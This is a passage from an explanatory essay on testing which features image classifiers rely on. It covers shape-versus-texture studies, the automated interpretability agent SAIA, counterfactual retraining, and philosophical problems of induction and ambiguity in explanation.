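This is a better basis for comparison than an arbitrary setting, but it has two problems. Jiang and colleagues fitted the measure, using up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 pictures they later edited. It probably separates those pictures better than it would separate new ones, so part of the SDI may reflect any change to a picture, relevant or not. Their blur also damages outlines. At one representative setting, a measure of how well contours survive fell to 57% of its original value, so the loss of shape may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

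### Whether the results conflict

A network can favour texture in Geirhos and colleagues' test and depend more on shape in Burgert and colleagues' test, because the first measures which cue wins a conflict and the second measures how much recognition depends on each cue. Suppose that in ordinary photographs a network gets 5 points of evidence for "cat" from ears and paws and 3 from fur. Removing the ears and paws lowers the score more than removing the fur. But if elephant skin covers the whole image, including the background, texture contributes 6 points instead of 3. That outweighs the 5 points from the cat's shape, so the network answers "elephant". Jiang and colleagues also say that the two findings don't inherently contradict each other.

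The experiments agree that the standard ResNet-50 does not depend heavily on *global* shape. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted global shape with texture, and the network kept 83% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues disrupted global shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly, using pairs of images generated from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both images. Guessing among the nine categories would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs. A ResNet-50 succeeded on 16.7%, and EVA-CLIP, a vision transformer trained with captions, succeeded on 77.8%.

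A network might pass this test using only small details where the pieces meet. Doshi and colleagues checked this with BagNets, networks that use only small regions of an image, at most 33 pixels wide. The best BagNet labels 61% of ImageNet pictures correctly but got only 5.5% of the pairs right, so the joins don't reveal the answer. However, the test images come from a diffusion model, which may produce only some of the arrangements that matter in photographs.

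Training on stylised pictures greatly raised the shape share but hardly improved performance on these pairs. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that shuffling the pieces of an image lowers accuracy in much the same way for a network trained on stylised pictures as for an ordinary one. The rise in shape share from 22% to 81% therefore isn't good evidence that the retrained network recognises whole shapes. Doshi and colleagues point out that the shape share also rises if a network merely gets worse at using texture.

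Researchers still disagree about which local details the standard networks use. Burgert and colleagues say the networks use small contours, while Jiang and colleagues' results favour texture. Neither set of edits separates the two cleanly. A safer claim is that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in the standard way recognises many objects from local detail and makes little use of how the large parts fit together.

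### What to do after a refutation

When a prediction fails, the tester can drop the hypothesis, narrow it or fault the test. All three can be reasonable, but the last two can also protect a favourite hypothesis from any result. Popper accepted a change to a theory only if it didn't make the theory harder to refute.

In the harbour test, the tester might suspect that the dry ground still looked wet. This objection is fair if people who haven't seen the classifier's scores agree after looking at the pictures. The tester then has to check the pictures that supported the hypothesis just as strictly, make better ones, and keep the prediction of 0.2. Saying that the classifier "senses" water whenever it sees a boat would only rescue the hypothesis, because no picture of a boat could count against an explanation that applies whether or not the score falls.

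Narrowing a claim works in a similar way. A tester can fairly narrow a claim about water to "The classifier relies on open sea" if they test the new claim on new pictures of open sea and report that the original one failed. If the tester splits water into ten kinds and keeps the one with the largest effect, the correction for multiple tests applies. Each exception also makes the claim less useful, and one that holds only for white yachts at noon could be true but of almost no use to a harbour authority.

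Kim and colleagues judged their new images partly by whether they gave the expected result. Training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised the shape score, and the researchers counted this in the images' favour. But if testers accept only tests that confirm this expectation, they can never discover that one of the training methods doesn't work. Kim and colleagues also had better evidence that didn't depend on any network's answers, since people agreed far more often about what the new images showed (0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture).

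The case for dropping a hypothesis is strongest when tests with different weaknesses all find little or no effect. To test whether a classifier relies on water to recognize boats, the tester could edit the water out with a generative model, photograph the same boats at high and low tide, and paste boats onto photographs of fields. If each method had a 20% chance of hiding a real effect, and the methods failed independently, the chance that all three would hide it would be $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. If the boat score hardly changes in any of the tests, the tester should drop the hypothesis, at least for the kinds of picture tested. Three edits from the same generator would be much weaker evidence, because one fault in the generator could spoil all three.

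## Software that forms and tests hypotheses by itself

Testing one hypothesis about a boat classifier by hand takes a lot of work. Someone has to suspect that the classifier relies on water, make the pictures, check them, read the scores and decide what to try next. Researchers have built programs that do most of this without help. They can run many more trials than a person would, but a flaw in a program's design affects all of its trials.

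### How SAIA works

SAIA, short for Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent, is the program that Li and colleagues tested on their 130 models. It uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that writes and runs short pieces of code. The language model starts with a classifier and the name of a class. Its code can score any picture, fetch the ImageNet photographs with the highest scores, generate pictures from a description, edit a picture according to a written instruction, and ask another model what a set of pictures has in common. For the class "boat", a run could go like this:

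1. The language model looks at high-scoring pictures and lists attributes that might raise the score, such as open sea, white hulls or sunshine.
2. It writes code that tests the list, for example by generating boats at sea and boats on trailers, or by turning a white hull red.
3. It reads the scores, revises the list and runs more experiments until it settles on a conclusion, such as "the classifier prefers boats on open sea".
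4. A separate language model reads this conclusion and describes ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. An image generator makes the pictures, and the classifier scores them.
5. If the average scores of the two sets are far enough apart, SAIA stops. Otherwise the original language model receives the pictures and their scores, looks for a better explanation and begins again.

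In one run, SAIA concluded that a classifier scored teddy bears higher in educational settings. New pictures scored highest when they showed a child playing with the bear, so SAIA tested that explanation instead. Most runs take two to four rounds, and the limit is ten. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

SAIA builds on MAIA, an agent that some of the same researchers introduced in 2024. MAIA also proposes attributes, runs experiments and revises its hypotheses, but it reports its conclusion without steps 4 and 5. Those steps matter because SAIA has to predict scores for pictures it didn't use to form the hypothesis.

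Repeating these steps makes them easier to pass by luck. Suppose a program accepts a conclusion if at least 15 of the 20 pictures score as predicted, and each picture has an even chance of doing so when the conclusion is worthless. A worthless conclusion then passes about 2.1% of the time. If the program tries ten of them, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.021)^{10}\approx 0.19$$

SAIA compares averages instead of counting pictures, but it can also make up to ten attempts. Anyone who uses such a program should therefore test its final conclusion again on pictures made after the last round.

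### 130 models with a known answer

Nobody knows whether SAIA's conclusion about an ordinary classifier is right, so Li and colleagues built 18 kinds of reliance into their test models. These include reliance on an object's colour or material, its background, its state (such as whether somebody is typing on a keyboard), and the age or gender of the person with it. Some models reverse a common association. For example, one tie detector scores ties higher when women wear them.

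A number $\alpha$ sets how far a model's score falls when the object is present but the attribute is missing. The paper describes $\alpha$ inconsistently. The main text calls it a multiplication factor, which would make a high $\alpha$ a small reduction, but also says that higher values mean stronger reliance. In the appendix, accuracy falls only slightly for values up to 0.3 and collapses above 0.5, which fits stronger reliance. The same list gives $\alpha=1$ as "no discount", probably a slip for $\alpha=0$. The most likely formula is

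$$\text{score}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{detector's score}$$

If the detector score is 0.8 and the image lacks the attribute the model relies on, the model would then return 0.08 at $\alpha=0.9$ and 0.4 at $\alpha=0.5$, the two settings in the main experiments.

To grade a conclusion, Li and colleagues generated ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low, and calculated the share that scored as expected. SAIA's grades rose over the rounds towards those of the true descriptions. They were higher than MAIA's, although MAIA had the same tools and language model for this comparison. They were also higher than the best of ten separate MAIA runs, so SAIA's advantage doesn't come only from having more attempts.

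A description can get a good grade for predicting scores without naming the right attribute. For example, "Boats on a flat blue surface" might predict all 20 scores for a classifier that relies on water. Li and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4 which of two descriptions was closer in meaning to the true one, and it chose SAIA's more often than the other methods'.

### Two attributes at once

Ten further models each relied on two attributes. Five of them gave their full score only if both were present, and five gave it if either was. For a bench detector that relies on wood and beaches, the scores look like this:

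| Bench | Model that needs both | Model that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden, on a beach | full | full |
| Wooden, in a park | reduced | full |
| Metal, on a beach | reduced | full |
| Metal, in a park | reduced | reduced |

SAIA identified both attributes in four of the five models that needed both, and MAIA did so in none. This is encouraging, but five models is a small sample, and a sign test gives a p-value of 0.125. In the five models that needed only one attribute, SAIA identified both in one, and MAIA in none.

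The table shows why these models are harder. The score for a wooden bench on a beach falls only when both attributes change, so somebody who changes one at a time will see no drop and may decide that neither matters.

Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stopped too early, after finding one attribute. That can explain only one of its four failures, because in the other three it found neither attribute. They also mention that it sometimes found a related attribute instead, which is a better explanation. Its conclusion for the bench detector was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", probably because such benches are often wooden.

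### What SAIA's own check leaves out

SAIA's check covers only two of the four combinations of boat and water, because its instructions require the target object in both sets of pictures. For boats, it would compare boats with water to boats without it. This can show that water raises a boat's score, but not whether the classifier would label an empty lake "boat". The benchmark can't reveal this gap, because its models return a low score whenever the object is missing.

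This could hide a serious fault. If a classifier labels bird feeders "hummingbird", SAIA might correctly report that hummingbirds score higher at a feeder, but never test a feeder without a hummingbird. The language model can generate such an image during its experiments, but it isn't required to. Adding ten pictures of the attribute alone and ten with neither the attribute nor the object would be a simple improvement.

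The two sets also aren't matched. The instructions keep the attribute fixed within a set and let everything else vary, which helps show that an effect is general. But if the generator tends to draw boats on trailers larger than boats at sea, the difference between the averages includes the effect of size. SAIA can also edit pictures, so the check could use edited pairs with a control edit.

Li and colleagues warn that the language model's assumptions may limit the hypotheses it proposes and lead to confirmation bias. They think this probably explains why SAIA did worse on models that reverse a common association, although its conclusions about those models also improved over the rounds. The image generator can have the same bias. It almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". If every picture shows a man, one can't tell from the scores whether gender matters.

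They tested this on a tie detector that scores higher when the wearer is a man, by controlling how often the generator drew a man when the prompt said "a person". SAIA found the reliance at every setting from 0% to 100%, but needed more rounds when the generator drew men more often. They also replaced half of the prompts with blank text, so that the generator returned unrelated pictures. In 80% of these trials, SAIA detected the problem and changed its approach or ignored the bad pictures. Unrelated pictures are easy to spot, though, and a subtler fault, such as always drawing boats on land with peeling paint, would be harder to detect.

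The results also depend on the quality of the generated images, and Li and colleagues expect more trouble with rare subjects. A newer language model might propose better hypotheses, but it couldn't test a claim about drained dry docks if the image generator draws them badly.

### Findings on CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, a program that detects objects in road scenes. SAIA concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories, and that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and detects bikers better from behind or at 45 degrees. The researchers then chose real photographs with and without each attribute. The table gives the average scores.

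| Program and class | Generated pictures, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences go in the same direction in real photographs as in generated ones, so traces left by the generator probably don't explain them. But the gap shrinks to 0.02 for teachers and 0.01 for wine glasses, and these averages have no margins of error. The gaps for YOLOv8 are much larger, but people on a crosswalk may be closer to the camera and less hidden than people on a pavement, so painting out the crosswalk would be a better test.

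Not all of these attributes are shortcuts. A classroom could be the only visible evidence that someone is a teacher, since a teacher photographed in a park may look like anybody else. Li and colleagues leave it to the people who use the classifier to judge which attributes are shortcuts.

### Changing a generator's hidden features

SAIA describes an attribute in words before it makes the pictures. Detect, the program presented in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026), makes the pictures first. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator controlled by thousands of internal numbers (9,088 in the paper's face generator). Many of these numbers each control one visible property, such as glasses, eyebrows or lighting.

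Detect generates a picture and calculates how strongly each number affects the classifier's score. It keeps the most influential ones from each layer of the generator and changes them one at a time, in the direction that should lower the score. A number counts as influential if

$$|F(x')-F(x)|>0.4\,|F(x)|$$

where $F$ is the score before its conversion to a probability, $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ is the changed one. A vision-language model then looks at both pictures and a map of the difference, and judges whether the change affects what the classifier should detect. For a classifier of glasses, adding or removing glasses is relevant and changing the eyebrows is not. Detect labels an influential but irrelevant feature spurious. If the feature is relevant, it adjusts the change until the classifier's answer only just flips, which shows where the classifier draws the line.

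In examples from Chen and colleagues, altering the eyebrows, the facial expression or the sunlight lowered the classifier's confidence that a person wore glasses, and sometimes changed its answer. They report that fully retrained convolutional networks tended to rely on local details that accompany the target, while a type of transformer tended to rely on conditions across the whole picture, such as the surroundings. Both face classifiers were more than 99% accurate at detecting glasses, so their accuracy didn't reveal that they relied on these other features. The two classifiers differed in both training and design, so the comparison doesn't show which led them to rely on different features.

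By their definition, one pair of pictures is enough to call a feature spurious. One pair supports a claim about one face, but a claim about the class would require counting results across many faces. The feature is also named only after the picture has been changed, so "the classifier relies on eyebrows" is a hypothesis that should be tested on new photographs.

The generator's numbers don't separate properties perfectly either. Changing one number may add glasses and also darken the skin around them. Detect then treats the whole change as relevant and ignores the shading, which avoids false alarms but could miss a classifier that relies on the shading. Some generators also have the same gap as SAIA's check. The car generator produces only cars, so it can't make an empty road to test whether a road alone is enough.

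### Retraining on pictures that a teacher has marked as errors

If a program can produce pictures that expose a shortcut, developers can also train the classifier on them. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). A counterfactual search changes each training picture until the classifier's answer flips, and a teacher judges whether the picture's true class has changed too. Suppose the search turns the water in a harbour scene into grass and the answer becomes "not boat". The boat is still there, so the teacher marks the new answer as an error. The developers then add the picture to the training set with the label "boat" and retrain the classifier.

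The teacher doesn't have to name or even suspect the shortcut, so anyone who can recognise a boat can do the job. But it takes a long time, because a set of 1,000 photographs with four altered pictures for each original needs 4,000 judgements. For most experiments, Bender and colleagues therefore used another network as the teacher, trained on data without the artificial correlation. A developer with a biased collection of photographs wouldn't usually have such a network.

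They measured success by dividing the test pictures into four groups, each class with and without the shortcut, and averaging the four accuracies. A boat classifier that responded only to water would get two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, for an average of 50%. The table shows this average before and after retraining. It also shows the result of adding pictures from the same kind of image generator without using the classifier's errors or a teacher.

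| Task (shortcut) | Before | Unguided pictures added | After CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | 51.1% | 54.9% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3% | 63.1% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7% | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue samples (hospital) | 55.3% | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles (size) | 65.9% | 65.9% | 83.9% |

The unguided pictures are a useful control because they show that extra generated pictures alone don't explain most of the gain. Bender and colleagues also tried a teacher that answered at random, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. This control is weaker, since random answers add wrongly labelled pictures, which would harm any classifier.

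### A comparison of detection and repair

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other repair methods on nine datasets for these tasks. Most datasets had only 1,000 pictures for training and validation, and very few of those pictures broke the correlation. CFKD had the highest average on six datasets and the second highest on two. On the remaining one, a version of the tissue task, it left the average at 75.4% and lowered the worst group's accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

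Both researchers also worked on the 2025 paper, so this isn't independent confirmation. The two papers give identical figures for CFKD in the five tasks above, so they probably report the same runs. The small datasets also made it hard to choose the best version of a repaired classifier. Most validation sets had two pictures in each rare group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

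The results on automatic detection are more discouraging. The four other methods require labels showing which training pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender first supplied the correct labels, then tried to obtain them with SpRAy, the heatmap-grouping method that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used to find the padding shortcut. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and was consistently accurate only for the simple squares. In one set of faces, only 20% of the 30 pictures it grouped as "not smiling, with a strong watermark" belonged there.

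The researchers had to make even these labels by hand, because automatic grouping almost never worked. They drew the groups on a map of the heatmaps. They knew what they were looking for, and doubt that somebody who didn't could have obtained the same labels. SpRAy also grouped tissue samples by a black bar across some of the pictures, and faces by the colour of the background. Nobody had planted these features. They may be real shortcuts, but the study didn't test whether they are.

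### Whether a successful repair confirms the hypothesis

If a boat classifier makes fewer mistakes after retraining on pictures of boats without water, that is only weak evidence that it had relied on water, because the new pictures could have helped in other ways. CFKD, for example, also improved classifiers when the researchers had planted no correlation. Bender and colleagues suggest that it corrected unknown shortcuts.

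A failed repair doesn't refute the hypothesis either. On the tissue samples, Bender and colleagues replaced their search method with each of three older ones and kept everything else the same. One left the average at 55.3%, and the other two lowered it to 48.4% and 50.8%. The classifier relied on the hospital's colours in every case, but these methods didn't produce the pictures needed to correct it.

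Measuring reliance before and after retraining gives more informative evidence. In the counterfactuals Bender and colleagues found for the original follicle classifier, the size of the follicle changed. After retraining, the cells inside the follicle changed instead, which biologists use to tell the stages apart. These examples suggest that the classifier had switched features, though a count over many pictures would be stronger evidence.

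A tester could do the same for boats with targeted edits. Suppose replacing the water lowers the boat score by 0.31 more than a control edit does. The tester retrains one copy of the classifier on harbour scenes with grass instead of water, and another on the same number of scenes with a different sky. If the difference falls to 0.02 in the grass copy and stays near 0.31 in the sky copy, training on the grass pictures has reduced the reliance on water. But the original difference of 0.31, measured before any retraining, is the evidence that the original classifier relied on water.

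Retraining can also test whether the classifier misses boats in a repair yard because it relies on water. If the grass copy no longer relies on water but misses as many of those boats as before, reliance on water wasn't the main reason. If it misses far fewer, and the sky copy doesn't, the result supports the claim, though the grass pictures might have helped in another way, such as by teaching the classifier to recognise hulls against a cluttered background.

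## What a passed test allows one to conclude: the problem of induction

In the invented example with 100 photographs of boats afloat, replacing the water with grass lowered the boat score by an average of 0.31 more than a control edit did. The tester had predicted a difference of at least 0.2, so the water hypothesis passed. But the hypothesis covers every daytime photograph of a single boat afloat with its hull in view, and the tester has edited only 100 of them. The problem of induction is the difficulty of justifying a step from examined cases to unexamined ones.

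The argument that such results can't prove the hypothesis has three premises:

1. The hypothesis makes a claim about all the images in a range, or about their average.
2. The tester has tried only some of those images.
3. Whatever the results were, a different classifier could give the same scores to the tested images and behave differently on the rest.

To see why the third premise holds, let $T$ be the set of tested images, including the edited versions, and let $f$ be the boat classifier. Now define

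$$g(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \in T\\ 0.5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Every test on $T$ gives the same result for $f$ and $g$. But $g$ gives every image outside $T$ the same score, so water doesn't affect its scores on those images. Since the test results fit both classifiers, they can't prove that the one under test is like $f$ rather than $g$.

Nobody would build $g$ on purpose, and trained networks rarely have such a neat exception, but the evidence for this comes from experience with other networks, not from the 100 results. Trained networks can also have surprising exceptions. The network in which Casper and colleagues planted features often labelled pictures with a fork "cicada", and a tester whose pictures contained no forks would not have noticed.

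A single counterexample can still refute a claim about every image, and the results still establish what happened in the 100 photographs themselves.

### Hume's version, and what differs for a network

David Hume, an 18th-century Scottish philosopher, asked why people expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them. Bread always has, but that supports the expectation only if unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic can't prove that they do, because a world in which bread stops nourishing people involves no contradiction. Experience can't prove it either, because anyone who argues that the assumption has worked so far and will therefore keep working is already using it. Hume concluded that people make such inferences out of habit, though he didn't think they could or should stop.

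A trained network avoids part of the problem of induction. Its weights stay the same until somebody changes them, so a photograph that scored 0.9 yesterday will score 0.9 today, apart from rounding differences between computers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) notes that networks are deterministic functions, so researchers can observe them and repeat any experiment exactly. For the boat classifier, the uncertain inference is therefore from tested images to untested ones, rather than from past to future.

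The number of images is finite, too. A picture of the size described earlier consists of 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows

$$256^{150{,}528}\approx 10^{362{,}507}$$

different pictures. Somebody who ran the classifier on all of them would know its whole behaviour without any induction. This is obviously impossible, but it shows that the difficulty comes from the size of the range and not from anything hidden or changeable in the classifier.

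The future matters again for claims about how well a classifier works in use. Watson describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It gave patients with asthma a low risk because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra attention saved many of them. In a hospital that relied on the model to choose who gets intensive care, the same prediction could be badly wrong, because these patients' treatment would have changed even though the model still computed the same function.

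### Water or a smooth blue-grey area

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that accepting induction doesn't settle what to predict, because the same observations fit many patterns. He called something "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have passed the same tests, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

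A less exotic rival of this kind to "the classifier relies on water" is that it relies on a large smooth blue-grey area, whatever that area is made of. If the water in all 100 harbour scenes is calm, replacing it with grass removes that area too, so both hypotheses predict a lower score, and their predictions differ only for new kinds of image.

| Image | Boat score if water matters | Boat score if a smooth blue-grey area matters |
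|---|---|---|
| Boat in a calm harbour (tested) | higher | higher |
| Same boat on grass (tested) | lower | lower |
| Same boat on a blue-grey tarpaulin | lower | higher |
| Same boat on a rough brown river | higher | lower |

A tester could spread a blue tarpaulin under a boat in a yard, or edit one into the harbour scenes. If the score falls as far as it did on grass, the classifier wasn't relying on just any blue-grey area. But it might still rely on a smooth one that reflects the hull. A boat on a polished blue floor would test that, and if the score fell again, somebody could propose that the reflection has to lie under an open sky.

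The tester can't finish this process, because there is a recipe for another rival. Let $W(x)$ be 1 if image $x$ shows water and 0 if it doesn't, and define

$$W'(x)=\begin{cases} W(x) & \text{if } x \in T\\ 1-W(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The hypothesis "The classifier relies on $W'$" fits every result in $T$ and predicts the opposite of the water hypothesis for every photograph outside $T$. Testing one more photograph can refute it, but we can then add that photograph to $T$ and construct a new $W'$ in the same way.

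A tester should take the blue-grey area seriously and ignore $W'$, but it is hard to say why. The definition of $W'$ mentions the tested images and that of "water" doesn't, though Goodman argued that this difference depends on which word one starts with. Somebody who had grown up with the word $W'$ would define water as "$W'$ in the tested images and the opposite of $W'$ in all others", and would find "water" the contrived word. Goodman proposed preferring entrenched words, meaning those that people have long used in successful predictions. This favours "green" over "grue" and works well for emeralds. It helps less with a classifier, because people found the word "water" useful for their own purposes, while the network learned from pixels without it and may use a feature that has no name.

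### What the replies to Hume and Goodman achieve

Popper agreed with Hume that no number of observations justifies a general claim, but argued that science can do without such a justification. He relied instead on corroboration, a report of how severely a hypothesis has been tested and how well it has stood up so far. The harbour scenes corroborate the water hypothesis, because the score could have stayed the same and didn't. That is an accurate description of the result, but it doesn't answer a harbour authority's question about what the classifier will do with next week's photographs. Popper advised acting on the best-tested theory, but critics such as the philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that a report about past tests gives no reason to do so unless it also implies something about the future.

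Random sampling does support a conclusion about untested images. Suppose the authority has an archive of 40,000 photographs of water without boats. The tester draws 60 at random, and the classifier labels none of them "boat". By the earlier calculation, the error rate in the archive could be up to 4.9%, or just under 2,000 photographs. The tester doesn't have to assume that the photographs resemble each other or that the classifier treats similar ones alike, because the calculation requires only that the draw be random.

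The guarantee covers only the archive, not photographs from a new camera or from a harbour with brown water. It also doesn't apply to 60 photographs from the top of a search engine's results, because the tester didn't draw them at random from any population of interest.

Sampling also makes Goodman's puzzle less urgent within the population sampled. If all the water in an archive is smooth and blue-grey, and nothing else in it is, the two hypotheses make the same prediction for every photograph there. An authority doesn't need to know which is true as long as it uses the classifier only on those photographs. It would need to know before using the classifier in a yard full of tarpaulins, which can also be smooth and blue-grey.

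Passing a severe test is evidence only against the rival hypotheses that the test could have detected. The tarpaulin test, for example, provides no evidence against the hypothesis that the classifier relies on the hull's reflection. A tarpaulin reflects almost nothing, so that hypothesis and the one being tested both predict a low score.

That leaves a preference for simple or natural features, which gives an easy reason to reject $W'$. But what is simple for a person may not be simple for a network. Water can be blue, brown, black or white with foam, so a program that starts from pixels needs a complicated rule to detect it. Averaging the colour of the lower half of the picture is much easier. A preference for features that are simple to compute would therefore favour the blue-grey area over water. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons, and it used position, though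 most people would have guessed shape. Experiments on other networks can show which features networks tend to learn, but applying their results to this one is another induction. The preference is still a good way to decide which rivals to test first.

### Looking inside the network

Unlike Hume's observers, a tester has a complete record of the mechanism, because every weight is stored in a file. If the tester could work out from the weights how the classifier arrives at "boat", they might not need to generalise from a sample of pictures. Mechanistic interpretability research pursues this aim by trying to recover the steps of a network's computation.

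Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR. This function gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and there is more than one way to compute it:

$$A \text{ XOR } B = (A \lor B)\land\neg(A\land B) = (A\land\neg B)\lor(\neg A\land B)$$

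The first formula checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The second checks for each of the two acceptable combinations. The intermediate steps differ, so a network that carries out the steps of one formula isn't carrying out the steps of the other.

The researchers first listed the network's circuits, or parts that might do the job alone. They found 85 that still gave every answer correctly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit's units could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 ways, all consistent with the units' activity. The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate formulas and searching for groups of units that could carry out the intermediate steps. A group passed only if changing its activity changed the output exactly as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each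 formula.

Untested inputs can't be the main reason for this, because the researchers had covered nearly everything the network was meant to handle. Its inputs were zeros and ones with a little random noise. Someone can know all of a network's behaviour and still not know how the network produces it.

None of the small networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on a single logic gate had exactly one circuit with one reading, and the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Choosing the circuits with the fewest parts still left more than one explanation. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so a large network with many tasks might be less ambiguous than its size suggests. The researchers couldn't list every circuit in a larger network they trained to tell the handwritten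 digits 0 and 1 apart, but they found 3,209 valid ones in its last few layers alone.

A reliance hypothesis is about behaviour, so it can be true whichever circuit is right. Not knowing which circuit is right matters if the tester uses one to predict the scores of untested images. One proposed circuit for the boat classifier might contain a water detector and another a detector of smooth areas, and both might pass every check. To choose between them, the tester would again need the image of the boat on the tarpaulin.

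Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a stricter standard. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activity layer by layer, and they argue that a network has one ideal explanation of this kind. This standard should exclude some of the competing circuits. But they define faithfulness over a particular distribution of inputs, so a match on harbour scenes wouldn't guarantee a match on repair yards.

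### Units that seem to change their meaning

Labelling a single unit also means generalising from some images to all images. A tester who finds that a unit responds to harbours, lakes and rivers may call it a water detector, but that label is based only on the photographs the tester ran through the network.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how misleading it can be to interpret a unit from a single dataset, in this case in a network trained on text. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. In text from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date, and in novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or a case. Each collection suggested a clear but different meaning for the unit. The researchers examined 25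 randomly chosen units and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across four collections.

A clear pattern wasn't a sign that a unit was special. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of ten sentences that most activated a unit, in 82% of the sets that most activated a random combination of units, and in 14% of the sets of ten random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens partly because the network represents similar sentences as nearby points, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The ten sentences furthest in any direction therefore tend to be close together and resemble each other, but they come from a different part of the space in each dataset. Some directions did have a consistent meaning across datasets, so the researchers recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets instead of giving up on interpretation.

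Image classifiers have a similar problem. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labelled 123 units of a scene-recognition network twice, once using the photograph collection ADE20k and once using Pascal. The two labels were very different for 60 units. Unit 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. The results of TCAV, which represents a concept as a direction inside the network, also depended on the collection. For the same 32 concepts, the directions from the two collections had an average similarity of 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

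Some of these differences may come more from the collections' contents than from the network. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k, so a method has many more opportunities to connect a unit with dogs in Pascal. But that supports the researchers' conclusion that such explanations apply only to images from the same distribution as the pictures that produced them. They advise using pictures similar to the network's training data. For the boat classifier, this would give the most relevant labels for harbour scenes but would not cover the repair yard.

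### Proving a claim for every image in a region

Mathematical proof can close the gap completely for some sets of images. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, give a small example with three inputs and two classes. For the inputs 0, 1 and 1, the network's scores are 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2, so it answers "class 2". Now keep the last two inputs at 1 and let the first take any value from 0 to 1. One hidden unit adds twice the first input, twice the second and once the third, so its value must lie between

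$$2\times0+2\times1+1=3 \quad\text{and}\quad 2\times1+2\times1+1=5$$

Carrying such limits through the rest of the network shows that the score for class 1 stays between 15 and 22, and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. The ranges don't overlap, so the network answers "class 2" for every value of the first input. The proof covers infinitely many values without testing any of them.

In general, let $S$ be a set of pixels that keep their values from a picture $x$. The set is a sufficient explanation if

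$$\arg\max_j f(x_S;\tilde x_{\bar S})_j=\arg\max_j f(x)_j \quad\text{for every } \tilde x \text{ with } \|\tilde x-x\|\le\epsilon$$

Here $\tilde x_{\bar S}$ gives the new values of all the other pixels, $\epsilon$ limits how far they may move from the original, and $\arg\max$ picks the class with the highest score. To find a small set, a program starts with all the pixels in $S$ and tries to free them one at a time. It leaves a pixel free if it can prove that the answer can't change. Methods that estimate sufficiency by trying out examples are much faster, but when Bassan and colleagues checked the sets chosen by such methods, most weren't sufficient.

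### How explanations and counterexamples determine each other

A proved explanation also gives information about the exceptions. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) define an explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees a given answer, whatever the other features are, and from which no value can be removed without losing that guarantee. They use "counterexample" in a special sense, for a set of the same kind that guarantees a *different* answer.

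Their main theorem is that every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise some image could match both, and the classifier would have to give it two different answers. For example, a classifier might answer "boat" whenever a picture contains water and either a hull or an open horizon.

| Guarantees "boat" | Guarantees "not boat" |
|---|---|
| Water and a hull | No water |
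| Water and an open horizon | No hull and no open horizon |

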